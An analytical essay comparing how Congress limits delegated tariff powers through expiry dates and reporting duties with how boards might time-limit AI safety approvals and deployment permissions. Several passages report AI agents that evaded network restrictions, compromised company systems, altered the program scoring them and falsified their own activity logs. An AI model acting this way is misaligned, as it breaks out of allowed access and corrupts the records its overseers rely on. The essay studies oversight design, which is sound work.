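The Senate did pass a resolution against the Canada emergency in April 2025, by 51 to 48, and later that year it voted to end three emergencies, over Canada, Brazil and the global trade deficit. In a November letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2025) urged Speaker Mike Johnson to bring all three resolutions up in the House, but the block meant he didn't have to.

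By 10 February 2026 the block had run out, and Johnson asked the House to restore it until 31 July. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he wanted to give the Supreme Court time to rule on the tariffs. The Court ruled against them ten days later. But it decided only whether an existing statute allowed the tariffs, and the House still had to decide whether it wanted them. The House had also adopted the first two rules before any court had ruled on the tariffs.

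Three Republicans joined all the Democrats to defeat Johnson's request. The next day, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canada emergency, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* recounts. Opponents of the tariffs got their vote because the block on voting had an expiry date. Once it lapsed, Johnson needed a majority to restore it, and a few defections were enough to stop him. If the block had been permanent, opponents would have needed a majority to remove it, and the leadership could probably have kept that question off the floor too.

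The resolution still had little chance of becoming law, because Trump was almost certain to veto it. The Council on Foreign Relations puts the odds of an override "between zero and nil" and argues that the expected veto affected the vote. Republicans who disliked the tariffs had little reason to anger the President over a resolution that would change nothing.

### Bills to make tariffs expire

Several bills would require Congress to approve a President's action, so its supporters would need the votes. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced one such bill for new tariffs, the Trade Review Act of 2025, in April of that year. The President would have to notify Congress within 48 hours of imposing a tariff and explain the reasons and likely effects. The tariff would end after 60 days unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. Duties that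 offset foreign subsidies or unfairly low prices would be exempt.

Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, would go further. His *Congressional Trade Powers Reform Act of 2026* (Wyden, 2026) would require Congress to approve tariffs under Sections 201, 232 and 301, and would repeal Sections 122 and 338. The President would send proposals to a new joint committee with its own nonpartisan economists and lawyers, which could then recommend a tariff to Congress for a quick vote. A proposed tariff would have to wait for approval, whereas the Trade Review Act would let a President impose a tariff at once and keep it for 60 days.

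Other bills would change the rules for emergencies. In 2024 a House committee approved a bill by Representative Chip Roy that would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress enacted a law approving it. The House Transportation Committee's *ANS to H.R. 3988* would also restrict repeated use of a power over the same emergency during a President's term, making it harder to get another 30 days by declaring the emergency again. A June 2026 draft from the Office of Representative Roy (2026) would also require Congress to approve each yearly renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who has sponsored a similar bill, complained to Roll Call that support for such reforms depends on which party holds the White House.

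Wyden argues that approval by Congress would make trade policy more stable, because tariffs now change abruptly from one administration to the next. This is plausible for tariffs that Congress approves, since a later President couldn't remove them without Congress unless the law allowed it. It is less clear for the 60-day version, because importers might pay a new tariff for two months without knowing whether it would last, and some would delay orders until Congress had voted.

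A better argument for these bills is that legislators could no longer protect a tariff by avoiding a vote, because the tariff would end without one. The House can change its rules to stop counting calendar days, but those rules cannot extend a tariff that expires by statute.

The tariffs on Canada show how much an approve-or-expire law could matter. In the Senate's April 2025 vote, 48 senators supported the emergency behind the tariffs, and in the House vote ten months later, 211 members did. Neither was a majority, yet the tariffs lasted until the Supreme Court ruled against them. Under an approve-or-expire law, they would probably have ended much sooner, although some members might have voted differently if the outcome had depended on their votes. The President would have pressed wavering Republicans much harder, but Republicans who privately disliked the tariffs would have had more reason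 to say so.

Opponents argue that a President needs to act quickly and make credible threats. When the White House threatened to veto the Trade Review Act, it said the bill would hamper responses to emergencies and foreign threats. The 60-day period would still let a President act quickly, but it could weaken the President's bargaining position. A foreign government that doubted Congress would approve a tariff could wait two months before conceding anything. This objection is serious if the country wants the President to have that leverage, but opponents who raise it assume that the threat should be credible even when most of Congress opposes it.

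Regular votes on tariffs might also bring back the lobbying and vote-trading that preceded the 1934 Act. Wyden's joint committee could limit this by giving Congress independent advice. A rule against amendments would help more, because members could not add a duty for a local industry in return for their support. A President who needed a few more votes could still write such favours into the proposal before sending it to Congress.

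The hardest problem for these bills is getting passed, because a President who would lose power can veto them and 34 senators can then sustain the veto. Congress can set an expiry date much more easily when it first grants a power, because the President needs its votes to get that power. The House used that advantage in 1934 to put a three-year limit on Roosevelt's authority, and Congress used it again in 2026 to limit the tariff powers in the Graham Act to five years.

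## Expiring authority for AI safety decisions

If Congress had let the 1934 tariff authority lapse, the power would have returned to Congress, because a President cannot change a tariff without a grant. By contrast, a company's managers can release a product unless somebody has the right to stop them, so a safety body's mandate mostly restrains a power the managers already hold. If a board copied the 1934 expiry clause into that mandate, managers would be free of that restraint once the mandate lapsed.

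### What should expire

A board can set an end date for the safety body's mandate, for each permission to deploy a model, or for the arrangement that lets someone other than the board decide. If nobody renews the mandate, the safety check ends. If nobody renews a permission, the model goes out of use, which removes the risk it posed. If nobody renews the arrangement, the decision returns to the board or to a trust, whose members know less about the model.

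The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, would put an end date on safety testing. The bill would bar developers from deploying an advanced model until the model met its safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Department of Energy would run the evaluation programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to a summary by the data company Quiver Quantitative. If the programme ended but the ban on untested models remained, no new model could qualify, because nobody would be running the tests. Ending the ban as well would let developers release models without testing.

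Anthropic's policy also contains a restraint that can lapse. If the company has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic reasons that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument is serious, but the restraint can end because the company's view of its rivals changes, even if the model is no less dangerous.

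An end date on permission to deploy would work the other way, but no major developer is known to have adopted one.

### A hypothetical 180-day grant

Suppose a company's board gives a safety committee authority for 180 days to approve deployments. The company already has Model A in use. On day 60, its researchers finish Model B, which is much more capable, and the committee approves it. Customers start building products on it. On day 120, AI agents running on Model B break into another company's network. The committee investigates, managers say they have fixed the fault, and by day 180 the board has not voted on anything.

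Suppose first that the committee's mandate lapses. Managers can then launch a Model C without asking anyone, and Model B stays in use. From day 120, managers therefore have a strong reason to delay the mandate's renewal. If the committee seems likely to demand that they withdraw Model B, they need only keep the renewal off the board's agenda for 60 days. The board could write into the bylaws that no model may launch without approval. New launches would then stop when the mandate ended, but Model B would keep running on its existing approval.

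Now suppose the committee keeps its mandate but every permission it has given ends on day 180. Model B must come out of use unless the committee renews its permission. Managers, rather than people worried about the model, have to win a vote, so they must explain the incident well enough to get it. Delay benefits rival companies and any committee member who can hold out for something else before agreeing to renew, as the United States has done with its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico.

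The date each period starts also matters. If each permission ran for 180 days from the committee's approval, Model B could stay in use until day 240, which is 120 days after the incident instead of 60.

Finally, suppose the decision returns to the board. The directors receive the committee's files, but they have not spent months working with the model. Committee members may gain from delay if they would rather not be responsible for a decision so soon after an incident. Members of Congress may have the same motive. Managers also gain from delay if the directors tend to trust whoever presents the case.

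In the delegation model, a principal does better by taking the decision back only if the delegate's bias is above about 0.29. An incident is a reason to suspect a bias that large. If 180 days pass without one, this rule would still replace better-informed judges with worse-informed ones, even though the passage of time isn't evidence of bias.

| What ends on day 180 | Model B | New launches | Who gains from delay |
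|---|---|---|---|
| The committee's mandate | Stays in use | Managers decide, unless the bylaws require approval | Managers who want to launch |
| Every permission to deploy | Comes out of use | Need the committee's approval | Rivals, and anyone who wants Model B withdrawn |
| The committee's right to decide, which returns to the board | Depends on an interim rule | Wait for the board | Committee members avoiding blame; managers, if directors defer to them |

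Letting the permissions expire seems the best of the three options, because the managers, who know the most about Model B, would have to produce the evidence. Bills that would make tariffs expire are meant to put the same burden on a President. The rule works only if the committee's mandate continues, because otherwise nobody could renew a justified permission.

### Dates, capability steps and incidents

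In the example, the shared deadline arrives 120 days after Model B's launch. A board could instead end a permission when a model becomes much more capable or when something goes wrong.

| What ends the permission | Day it ends | Days Model B has been in use | Days since the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| One date for all permissions | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| 180 days from each approval | 240 | 180 | 120 |
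| A capability step | 60 | 0 | Before the incident |
| An incident that the company recognises at once | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| An incident that the company recognises two months late | About 180 | About 120 | About 60 |

Aviation regulators already use triggers based on change. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes DO-330, a standard for the software tools that manufacturers use in certifying aircraft. A tool keeps its approval if the tool and its setting both stay the same. If only the setting changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, it must qualify again, though an impact analysis may show that some of the earlier work still holds. The burden of proof is always on the applicant, and the approval lapses if the applicant doesn't meet it.

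Zietsman contrasts this with the documents that govern AI systems, which by default remain valid forever. Zietsman proposes that each document list the events that end its validity, set a maximum interval and name the person who must start a review. The claim that no current AI instrument meets this standard deserves some caution, because the standard comes from Zietsman's own framework for writing these documents. Combining events with a maximum interval still seems right.

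*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates for high-risk AI systems that work in a similar way. A regulator could suspend or revoke a certificate after a serious incident, after finding that the evidence was wrong or incomplete, or when the system changed beyond its approved scope. It could also act when the government tightened its thresholds, so a model could lose its certificate without having changed. But because these are powers to revoke, the certificate would presumably stay in force if the regulator did nothing after an incident, whereas an expiry rule would end it.

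The weakness of any event-based trigger is that somebody has to declare that the event has happened, while a date needs no such decision. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point: "Rules do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it". In the example, managers could avoid the capability trigger by describing Model B as a modest improvement. Anthropic's own rule for analysing new models between its regular reports applies when the company itself determines that a model is "significantly more capable".

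A company can take a long time to understand an incident, even though incidents may seem harder to deny. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the company did not understand its significance until an audit in July, which showed that agents in training and evaluation had got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and another company's systems. With a two-month delay, the incident trigger in the example would take effect on about day 180, no earlier than the ordinary deadline.

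Increases in capability can be just as easy to miss if the trigger depends on a new product name. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports tests of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, done a few weeks apart. The earlier version finished one simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts and never finished a harder one. The later version finished the first attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the harder one in 3 of 10. A rule that applied only to new releases would have treated the two versions as the same model. The institute also found that Mythos Preview kept improving as it processed more text during an attempt, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (fragments of words). A customer with a larger budget can therefore get more dangerous behaviour from a model that the developer has not changed.

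A board can combine the triggers and let a permission end on whichever comes first. In the example, Model B would need a fresh approval on day 60. That approval would end when the company recognised the incident, or on day 180 if it had not done so by then. The date would end the permission even if people missed the other triggers or argued that they didn't apply.

### What term would have caught the change of 2026

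The institute's cyber tests show how much can change within one term. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that a model had finished "The Last Ones" for the first time. This simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Soon afterwards, GPT-5.5 became the second model to finish it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

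The institute then built a harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger security controls and no planted way in. On 1 December the institute reported that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network had taken five months to build, and the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said in a post that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

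These results need careful reading because the network had no active defenders and a configuration error gave the models extra starting access. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also stresses that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would behave differently. A permission to deploy normally covers a model with its safeguards on. But a committee that approved those safeguards in April would have judged whether they could contain a much weaker model.

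Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the institute began testing GPT-6.2 Astra 217 days later, on 10 November. A 180-day term starting on 7 April would have ended on 4 October, a few weeks after GPT-6 Astra appeared and before GPT-6.2 Astra did. This favorable timing depends entirely on the starting date. A term starting on 1 June would have ended on 28 November, after both models were out.

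If a capability step is equally likely on any day of a term, the average wait until the next expiry is half the term, or 90 days for a 180-day term and 45 days for a 90-day term. The longest wait is the whole term. The US government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in July, and GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Only a term of about two months or less would have guaranteed an expiry between those two launches.

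Even with a two-month term, the grant could have expired a week before anyone tested GPT-6 Astra, and the board would have renewed it on evidence about GPT-5.6. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared the two models on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones.

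A board that bases its term on the trend in AI capabilities may need to change the term when estimates of the trend change. The institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks, measured in an expert's working time, that the best models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. A board that wanted a fresh decision at each doubling would have chosen an eight-month term in November and one of less than five months in February. Over 180 days, tasks would become about 1.7 times as long at the older rate (2 to the power 5.9/8) and about 2.4 times as long at the newer one.

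Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of trend. That release alone brought more progress than a board would have expected over a 180-day term.

So the change in 2026 was a reason to use a capability trigger, with a fixed date as a backup. But a test used as a trigger can become too easy to detect the next advance in capability. By May, models were doing so well on the institute's shorter cyber tasks that it could estimate their time horizons only by limiting how much text they processed. The harder test was not ready until months later, and the models solved it the first time it was used.

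Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a way to tie expiry to how long testing takes. For each new generation of models, a developer would publish how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review. The developer would also commit in advance to what the reviewers must finish before it takes the next major step. They do not think the two durations need to match, because a review's length does not determine its quality. They are concerned with "review debt", the unresolved findings that a developer carries from one generation into the next. A rule about review debt would adjust automatically to the pace of development, whereas a board that sets a fixed term has to guess that pace beforehand.

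### Published proposals for time-limited approval

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would put time limits on AI developers, mostly under government control. The strictest would build the limit into computer chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip that would refuse certain work, such as a very large training run, unless its owner held a cryptographic licence. An authority would grant the licence to developers that had passed an audit. The licence could be time-limited, so the authority could revoke it by not issuing another. This would be harder for a company to ignore than an expiry date written in a policy. If ordinary use of the chip also required a licence, the authority could turn the chip off remotely, although the proposal would limit this power by always allowing some basic set of safe actions.

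*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes licences that expire after a chip has performed a set number of operations, instead of after a set number of days. The chip would then shut down or slow down until its operator obtained a new licence. A developer that trained models faster would have to renew sooner. This is only a partial advantage over an expiry date, because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of computation.

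The most modest proposal covers individual AI agents, and a company could adopt it on its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. Otherwise, an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in use and only a fifth had any procedure for shutting down old ones. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so they treat the figures as rough.

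Under the 2025 version of California's SB 813, an outside certifier's designation would have expired after three years, and the certifier could then have applied for a new one, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The attorney general could also have revoked a designation early, for example because the certifier's plan was materially misleading. A later version of the bill instead provides for "independent verification organizations", which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes as AI auditors that a state agency designates for their expertise.

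Governments may find it legally easier to let a licence expire than to revoke it. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal challenges that American AI rules might face, warns that a system of approvals may raise questions of procedural due process. This is the constitutional right to fair procedure, often including a hearing, before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. A developer whose licence ends on day 180 probably has a weaker claim to keep it on day 181 than a developer whose open-ended licence the government cancels. A private board doesn't face this constitutional problem, though its company may have promised customers a longer period of service.

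### Objections to expiry

The most practical objection is that directors will always renew. After six months, customers' products depend on Model B, and withdrawing it might break contracts and lose revenue. Directors who expect this may decide to renew before they read the evidence, making renewal as routine as the yearly renewal of national emergencies.

A board can reduce this pressure by making the lapse less drastic. In 1934 the Senate let existing trade agreements continue while the President's authority to make new ones ended. Similarly, when permission for Model B lapses, the board could let existing customers keep it with its riskiest functions switched off, or have the company move them back to Model A, while the company accepted no new customers. According to the Center for American Progress, the government asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 in a similar way, and the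 model began as a limited preview for a small group of partners. The board could also make the first term short, because withdrawing a model is least disruptive when few people depend on it.

The US government has shown that permission can be withdrawn and restored within weeks. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release, and the government was soon using it to shape release terms (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). In mid-June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after their release, and it lifted the restrictions about two weeks later (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). The technology site Noqta reports that Anthropic first had to install filters that blocked more than 99% of attempts to get around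 the models' rules. If that is right, losing permission led to a specific safety improvement. Directors would find it much harder to withdraw permission for their own company's established product, because these models were new and the order came from a government.

Competition makes it harder still. Each developer can slow itself down but not its rivals, so a company may lose its lead during a lapse while the public gains little safety. A capability trigger makes this worse because it stops the company just when the company has a new model that others cannot match. But the loss depends on how long the lapse lasts, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks of the planned date for the version it shelved. A company that knows the rule in advance can also prepare its evidence during training, so a sound model would be delayed only briefly. The delay is a bigger problem when the evidence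 is bad and fixing the problem would take a year. Directors would then need to believe that stopping was right even if their rivals continued, and a law that applied to every developer would do more than any clause in one company's policy.

Part-time directors also have limited patience. At a company with four models and 60-day terms, they would face 24 renewals a year, and by the tenth, many would probably approve whatever was put in front of them. Anthropic had a related problem when its original policy required a comprehensive assessment every three months, which led its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more thorough testing and better methods. In October 2024 the company moved towards a trigger based on change, requiring an assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods) or six months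 of accumulated improvements made after a model's initial training.

Boards could save effort in the same way by reviewing only models that have changed. The campaign group ControlAI proposed a licensing system that would automatically approve applications built on an approved model if they brought no significant capability upgrade. That would remove most renewals from the agenda, but it would also reward managers for calling an upgrade insignificant. The aviation rule is better here because an applicant who wants to skip a new review has to show why the old one still applies. A director with time for only a few questions could ask managers to show the same.

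Finally, the delegate usually prepares the case for its own renewal. A safety committee has an incentive to describe its term as a success, and managers who want Model B renewed will choose which tests to show. Directors could ask an outside reviewer to report before the vote, if the timetable allows. Under its policy, Anthropic asks external reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report, which they may receive up to a week after the board does. A board that voted promptly would not have the review. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this. A renewal clause could require it now by setting the vote at least 37 days after the board receives the report.

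Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the record of what an AI agent did should come from the system that monitored it, never from the agent. In the OpenAI incident, agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. Anyone who used those logs to decide whether to renew the agents' permissions would have relied on records the agents had falsified.

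## What the President must report to Congress on trade

Whoever delegates a power relies heavily on what the delegate reports when deciding whether to renew it. Congress has written many reporting duties into trade law, which require the President or another official to give it specified information by specified dates. Presidents have met some of these duties to the day and ignored others for years, depending largely on what they would lose by not reporting.

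### The USMCA from first notice to final vote

Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) has the fullest set of reporting duties. TPA-2015, the U.S. Congress's *114th Congress Public Law 26*, lists what the President must send to Congress and when, from three months before talks begin until an agreement takes effect. The USMCA went through the whole sequence, and the dates appear in the Senate Finance Committee's *United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement Implementation Act* (2020) and in a short timeline by the Congressional Research Service (2020).

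At least 90 days before opening trade talks, the President must give Congress written notice of the starting date and the specific US objectives. Robert Lighthizer, then the USTR, sent this notice for the NAFTA renegotiation on 18 May 2017. The day before, he had met the Senate's advisory group on negotiations, a panel of senators that TPA-2015 created (the House has its own). The USTR must also publish a detailed summary of the objectives at least 30 days before talks. Lighthizer's office did so on 17 July, and talks with Canada and Mexico began on 16 August, the earliest date allowed under both rules.

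During negotiations, the USTR must keep the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee "fully apprised", meet with any member of Congress who asks, and give members access to relevant documents, including classified ones. Finance Committee staff attended the USMCA negotiations. After seven formal rounds, the governments kept negotiating by telephone and in meetings between ministers. The committee later insisted that substantive informal sessions also counted as key meetings, which may be a sign of some friction over how much the USTR had shared.

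On 31 August 2018, Trump notified Congress that he intended to sign an agreement with Mexico, and with Canada "if it is willing". (The Congressional Research Service dates the notice a day earlier.) Congress therefore received notice before anyone knew whether Canada would join. Trump had to give 90 days' notice before signing, so he could not wait much longer if Mexico's President was to sign before leaving office on 1 December. The text was published on 30 September, with Canada included, and the governments signed it on 30 November.

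The President then had 60 days to list the American laws that would need to change, and the International Trade Commission had 105 days to estimate the economic effects. The list arrived on the sixtieth day. A government shutdown delayed the Commission's study until April 2019. The Commission estimated that the agreement would raise American output by $68.2 billion (0.35%) and employment by 176,000 jobs (0.12%).

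Trump submitted the bill on 13 December 2019. Fast track gives Congress up to 90 days of session, but the House passed the bill in six days and the Senate passed it in January. Senator Pat Toomey tried to amend it to require Congress's approval for any expiry of the agreement under its sunset clause, but the Finance Committee's chairman ruled the amendment out of order. The ban on amendments protected the agreement, but it also prevented Congress from giving itself a vote on whether the agreement expires.

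| Step | Rule in TPA-2015 | Date for the USMCA | Actual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of talks | At least 90 days before they start | 18 May 2017 | 90 days |
| Published objectives | At least 30 days before talks | 17 July 2017 | 30 days |
| Notice of intention to sign | At least 90 days before signing | 31 August 2018 | 91 days |
| Publication of the text | At least 60 days before signing | 30 September 2018 | 61 days |
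| Advisory committees' reports | Within 30 days of the notice of intention to sign | 30 September 2018 | 30 days |
| List of changes to American law | Within 60 days after signing | 29 January 2019 | 60 days |
| International Trade Commission's study | Within 105 days after signing | 18 April 2019 | 139 days |
| Final text and draft plan for administrative action | At least 30 days before the bill | 30 May 2019 | 197 days |
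| Votes in the House and Senate | Within 90 days of session in total | 19 December 2019 and 16 January 2020 | 6 and 34 calendar days after the bill |

The administration took the deadlines seriously, meeting several of them on the last possible day. But the text Congress approved differed from the one the administration had published 14 months earlier. In June 2019, Speaker Nancy Pelosi appointed a group of House Democrats to negotiate changes in return for their support. They kept these talks confidential from most other members of Congress. On 10 December they reached a deal with the administration, and the three governments signed an amendment the same day. The amendment strengthened the enforcement of labour and environmental rules, removed a ten-year guarantee of market protection for certain medicines, and changed the rules on steel in cars.

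Most legislators first saw these changes when the governments published them, days before the House vote. The Commission had already finished its study, so Congress had no estimate from it of what the new steel rule would cost. The Finance Committee also did not get to hold a "mock markup", an informal session in which members propose changes to a draft bill before the President submits it. It had held one for every earlier free trade agreement. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress clarify when a revised text requires a new submission and waiting period.

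The House Democrats learned more than TPA-2015 entitled them to because the administration needed their votes. Members whose votes it did not need had only the information the law required, which covered an earlier version of the agreement.

### How Congress can withdraw fast track

A President who neglects these duties risks losing fast track for the agreement. While the USMCA was pending, the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2019) pointed out that without fast track, the implementing bill would face amendments and a filibuster like any other bill.

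A President who breaks these requirements does not automatically lose fast track. *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements*, a 2016 Congressional Research Service report, calls the requirements "not self-enforcing" because Congress has to decide that the President has broken them. To withdraw fast track in both chambers, each house must pass a procedural disapproval resolution within 60 days of the other. Like a resolution against extending TPA, it does not need the President's signature. The resolution must declare that the President "failed or refused to notify or consult", but TPA-2015 also counts an agreement that makes no progress towards Congress's objectives as such a failure, so Congress can use the resolution to object to an agreement's content as well as to a missing report.

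Here too, the trade committees can prevent a vote. In the Senate, the resolution reaches the floor only if the Finance Committee reports it. In the House, both Ways and Means and the Rules Committee must report it. The trade committees are well placed to judge a lapse because they know best what the USTR has told them, but a committee majority that likes an agreement can overlook almost any lapse.

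TPA-2015 also lets either house alone withdraw fast track from its own proceedings. The Senate can do this if the Finance Committee meets on the implementing bill and fails to support it, but opponents of the agreement would usually need 60 votes to end debate on the withdrawal. They seem to have little reason to use this procedure, since 51 senators can defeat the agreement itself.

At least 180 days before signing an agreement, the President must report any proposals that might require changes to trade remedy laws, such as those against unfairly cheap imports. Either house may then resolve that the proposals conflict with Congress's objectives. TPA-2015 specifies no effect of this finding on the bill. But once a committee has reported such a resolution, its house can no longer use the quick procedure for a procedural disapproval resolution on the same agreement. A committee could therefore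 shield an agreement from the penalty of procedural disapproval by formally objecting to part of it, as the Congressional Research Service observes.

The House has a much simpler method, which is to switch off the fast-track deadlines for a bill. It switched off two of them for the Colombia agreement with a single-sentence resolution, *H. Res. 1092* (2008). According to Roll Call's *House Approves Stopping the Clock on Colombia Free-Trade Deal* (2008), Pelosi complained that President Bush had "abandoned traditions of consultation" by submitting the agreement without the consent of Democratic leaders. The law did not require their consent, so she was describing a custom. She also wanted help for the American economy in exchange. The Los Angeles Times' *Colombia trade pact on hold* quotes her saying that Congress should do more for the economy first, and offering to work with Bush on a second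 stimulus package. Neither house took up the agreement again during that Congress.

The penalty therefore applies only if a majority, and especially its leaders, want to use it. A President can file every report on time and still lose the quick vote, and one with allies running the committees could probably miss several deadlines without losing it. The threat still gives a President good reason to comply, because a missed deadline would give opponents a respectable justification for withdrawing the quick vote. It may also explain why the Trump administration reopened a signed agreement in 2019 to satisfy a Speaker who had previously suspended the timetable for a trade vote.

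TPA-2015 has one penalty that needs no vote. If the President makes a side deal with a foreign government and does not disclose it before the bill is introduced, the side deal has no force under American law or in any dispute settlement body. This disclosure duty is probably the best designed in the Act, because a foreign government that wants its side deal to have legal force has its own reason to insist that the President tell Congress.

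### Reports that a President can skip

The threat to withdraw fast track works only until Congress votes on an agreement. TPA-2015 also requires reports on later events, when the agreement is already law and Congress has no fast-track vote left to withhold. For example, if the United States imposes a penalty under a trade agreement, the President has a year to report whether the penalty changed the other country's behaviour. The threat also has no effect on a President who makes agreements outside TPA.

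Section 232 imposes reporting duties without any such penalty. The Commerce Department must publish the unclassified part of its findings, but the statute sets no deadline. In May 2020 the department began investigating electrical transformers and asked the public for comments. President Trump took no action on the findings within the statutory period, and the department did not release its report until July 2021, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2021). People who had submitted comments waited more than a year to see the findings.

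Congress tightened the disclosure rules for international agreements in general with a law that took effect in September 2023. Every month, the State Department must send congressional leaders and the foreign affairs committees the texts of newly concluded agreements and explain the legal authority for each. It must publish most of them within 120 days of their taking effect. The law also covers non-binding arrangements that could significantly affect foreign policy, which the older rules had left out. Small trade deals should now be harder to overlook. But a late filing does not by itself cancel a deal, so the penalty is weaker than under TPA's rule on hidden promises.

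Congress doesn't always use the reports it requests. In 1995 it passed a law that ended many regular reporting requirements four years later, with some exceptions, in effect admitting that it had asked for more than it needed. An official who expects nobody to read a report has little reason to write it carefully, so adding a reporting duty may achieve less than attaching a consequence to an existing one.

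### The withheld report on cars

The Commerce Department began a Section 232 investigation of imported cars and car parts on 23 May 2018. It found that the imports threatened national security and sent its report to Trump on 17 February 2019, the last of the 270 days the statute allows. On 17 May, Trump announced that he agreed with the finding, but he ordered negotiations with the European Union, Japan and others instead of imposing a tariff.

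Section 232 gives such negotiations 180 days, after which the President must either act or publish a decision to take no further action. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, put the deadline at 14 November. It complained that Trump had neither made a decision nor told Congress his plans, and suggested that he might have lost the power to restrict car imports under this investigation by missing the date.

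Because the report was still secret, carmakers and foreign governments faced the threat of a tariff without being able to examine the findings behind it. Toomey drafted a provision requiring publication, and Congress included it in a spending law that Trump signed on 20 December 2019. The law gave the Commerce Department 30 days to publish the report in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. When he signed the law, Trump said he would apply the provision consistently with his constitutional authority to control sensitive information.

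On 17 January 2020, two days before the deadline, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the executive branch legal advice, concluded that the President could withhold the report. Its opinion, *Publication of a Report to the President* (2020), rests mainly on executive privilege, the President's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress and the public. The lawyers argued that a cabinet secretary's advice to the President is confidential and that releasing it could weaken the American position in the trade talks. They accepted that Congress might have a legitimate interest in eventually seeing the report, but thought this interest too general to outweigh secrecy while the talks continued.

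BloombergQuint's *Trump Gets DOJ’s Nod to Keep Auto-Tariff Report Under Wraps* reports that Toomey replied that the Commerce Department was "willfully violating federal law". A group of House Democrats wrote to Trump that the secrecy broke two laws, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *New Democrat Coalition members accuse Trump of breaking law*. The Cause of Action Institute, a legal group that had sued for the report, argued that the report existed only because Congress had delegated a tariff power to the President on condition that one be written, so Congress could decide when the public would read it.

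This seems the better argument. Privilege may protect advice that a President seeks privately, but this report was a condition of using a power that belongs to Congress. The executive's concern about the talks was more reasonable, since a negotiator may not want the other side to know which remedies the President is considering. But the department could have published its findings about the car industry and held back its recommendations for a while.

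The deadline of 19 January 2020 passed, and the President lost no power. The Biden administration posted the report online on 6 July 2021, 534 days late. The law required publication in the Federal Register, which was scheduled for 8 November, according to the Department of Commerce's *Publication of a Report on the Effect of Imports of Automobiles* (2021). Later in July 2021, just before a court hearing, the department agreed to release another withheld report, on uranium, according to *Litigation Update* (2021) by the Cause of Action Institute, the plaintiff in that case. A lawsuit can evidently help force disclosure, though this one took almost two years and succeeded under a different President.

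The reasoning in the report on cars, which was eventually made public, depended heavily on who owned the factories. The department argued that foreign-owned carmakers in the United States might refuse to share their research in wartime, so the military needed American-owned producers, which it identified as General Motors, Ford and Tesla. It found that these firms accounted for 20% of the world's research spending on car production and 7% of that on parts. Many people would have challenged the assumption about foreign-owned factories if they had seen it in 2019. *U.S. releases confidential Trump report on foreign auto threat* (Shepardson, 2021) quotes Toomey's statement that "a quick glance confirms what we expected". In March 2025, Trump used the same investigation as the basis for a 25% tariff on imported cars, so he still had the power despite the missed deadline and the long secrecy.

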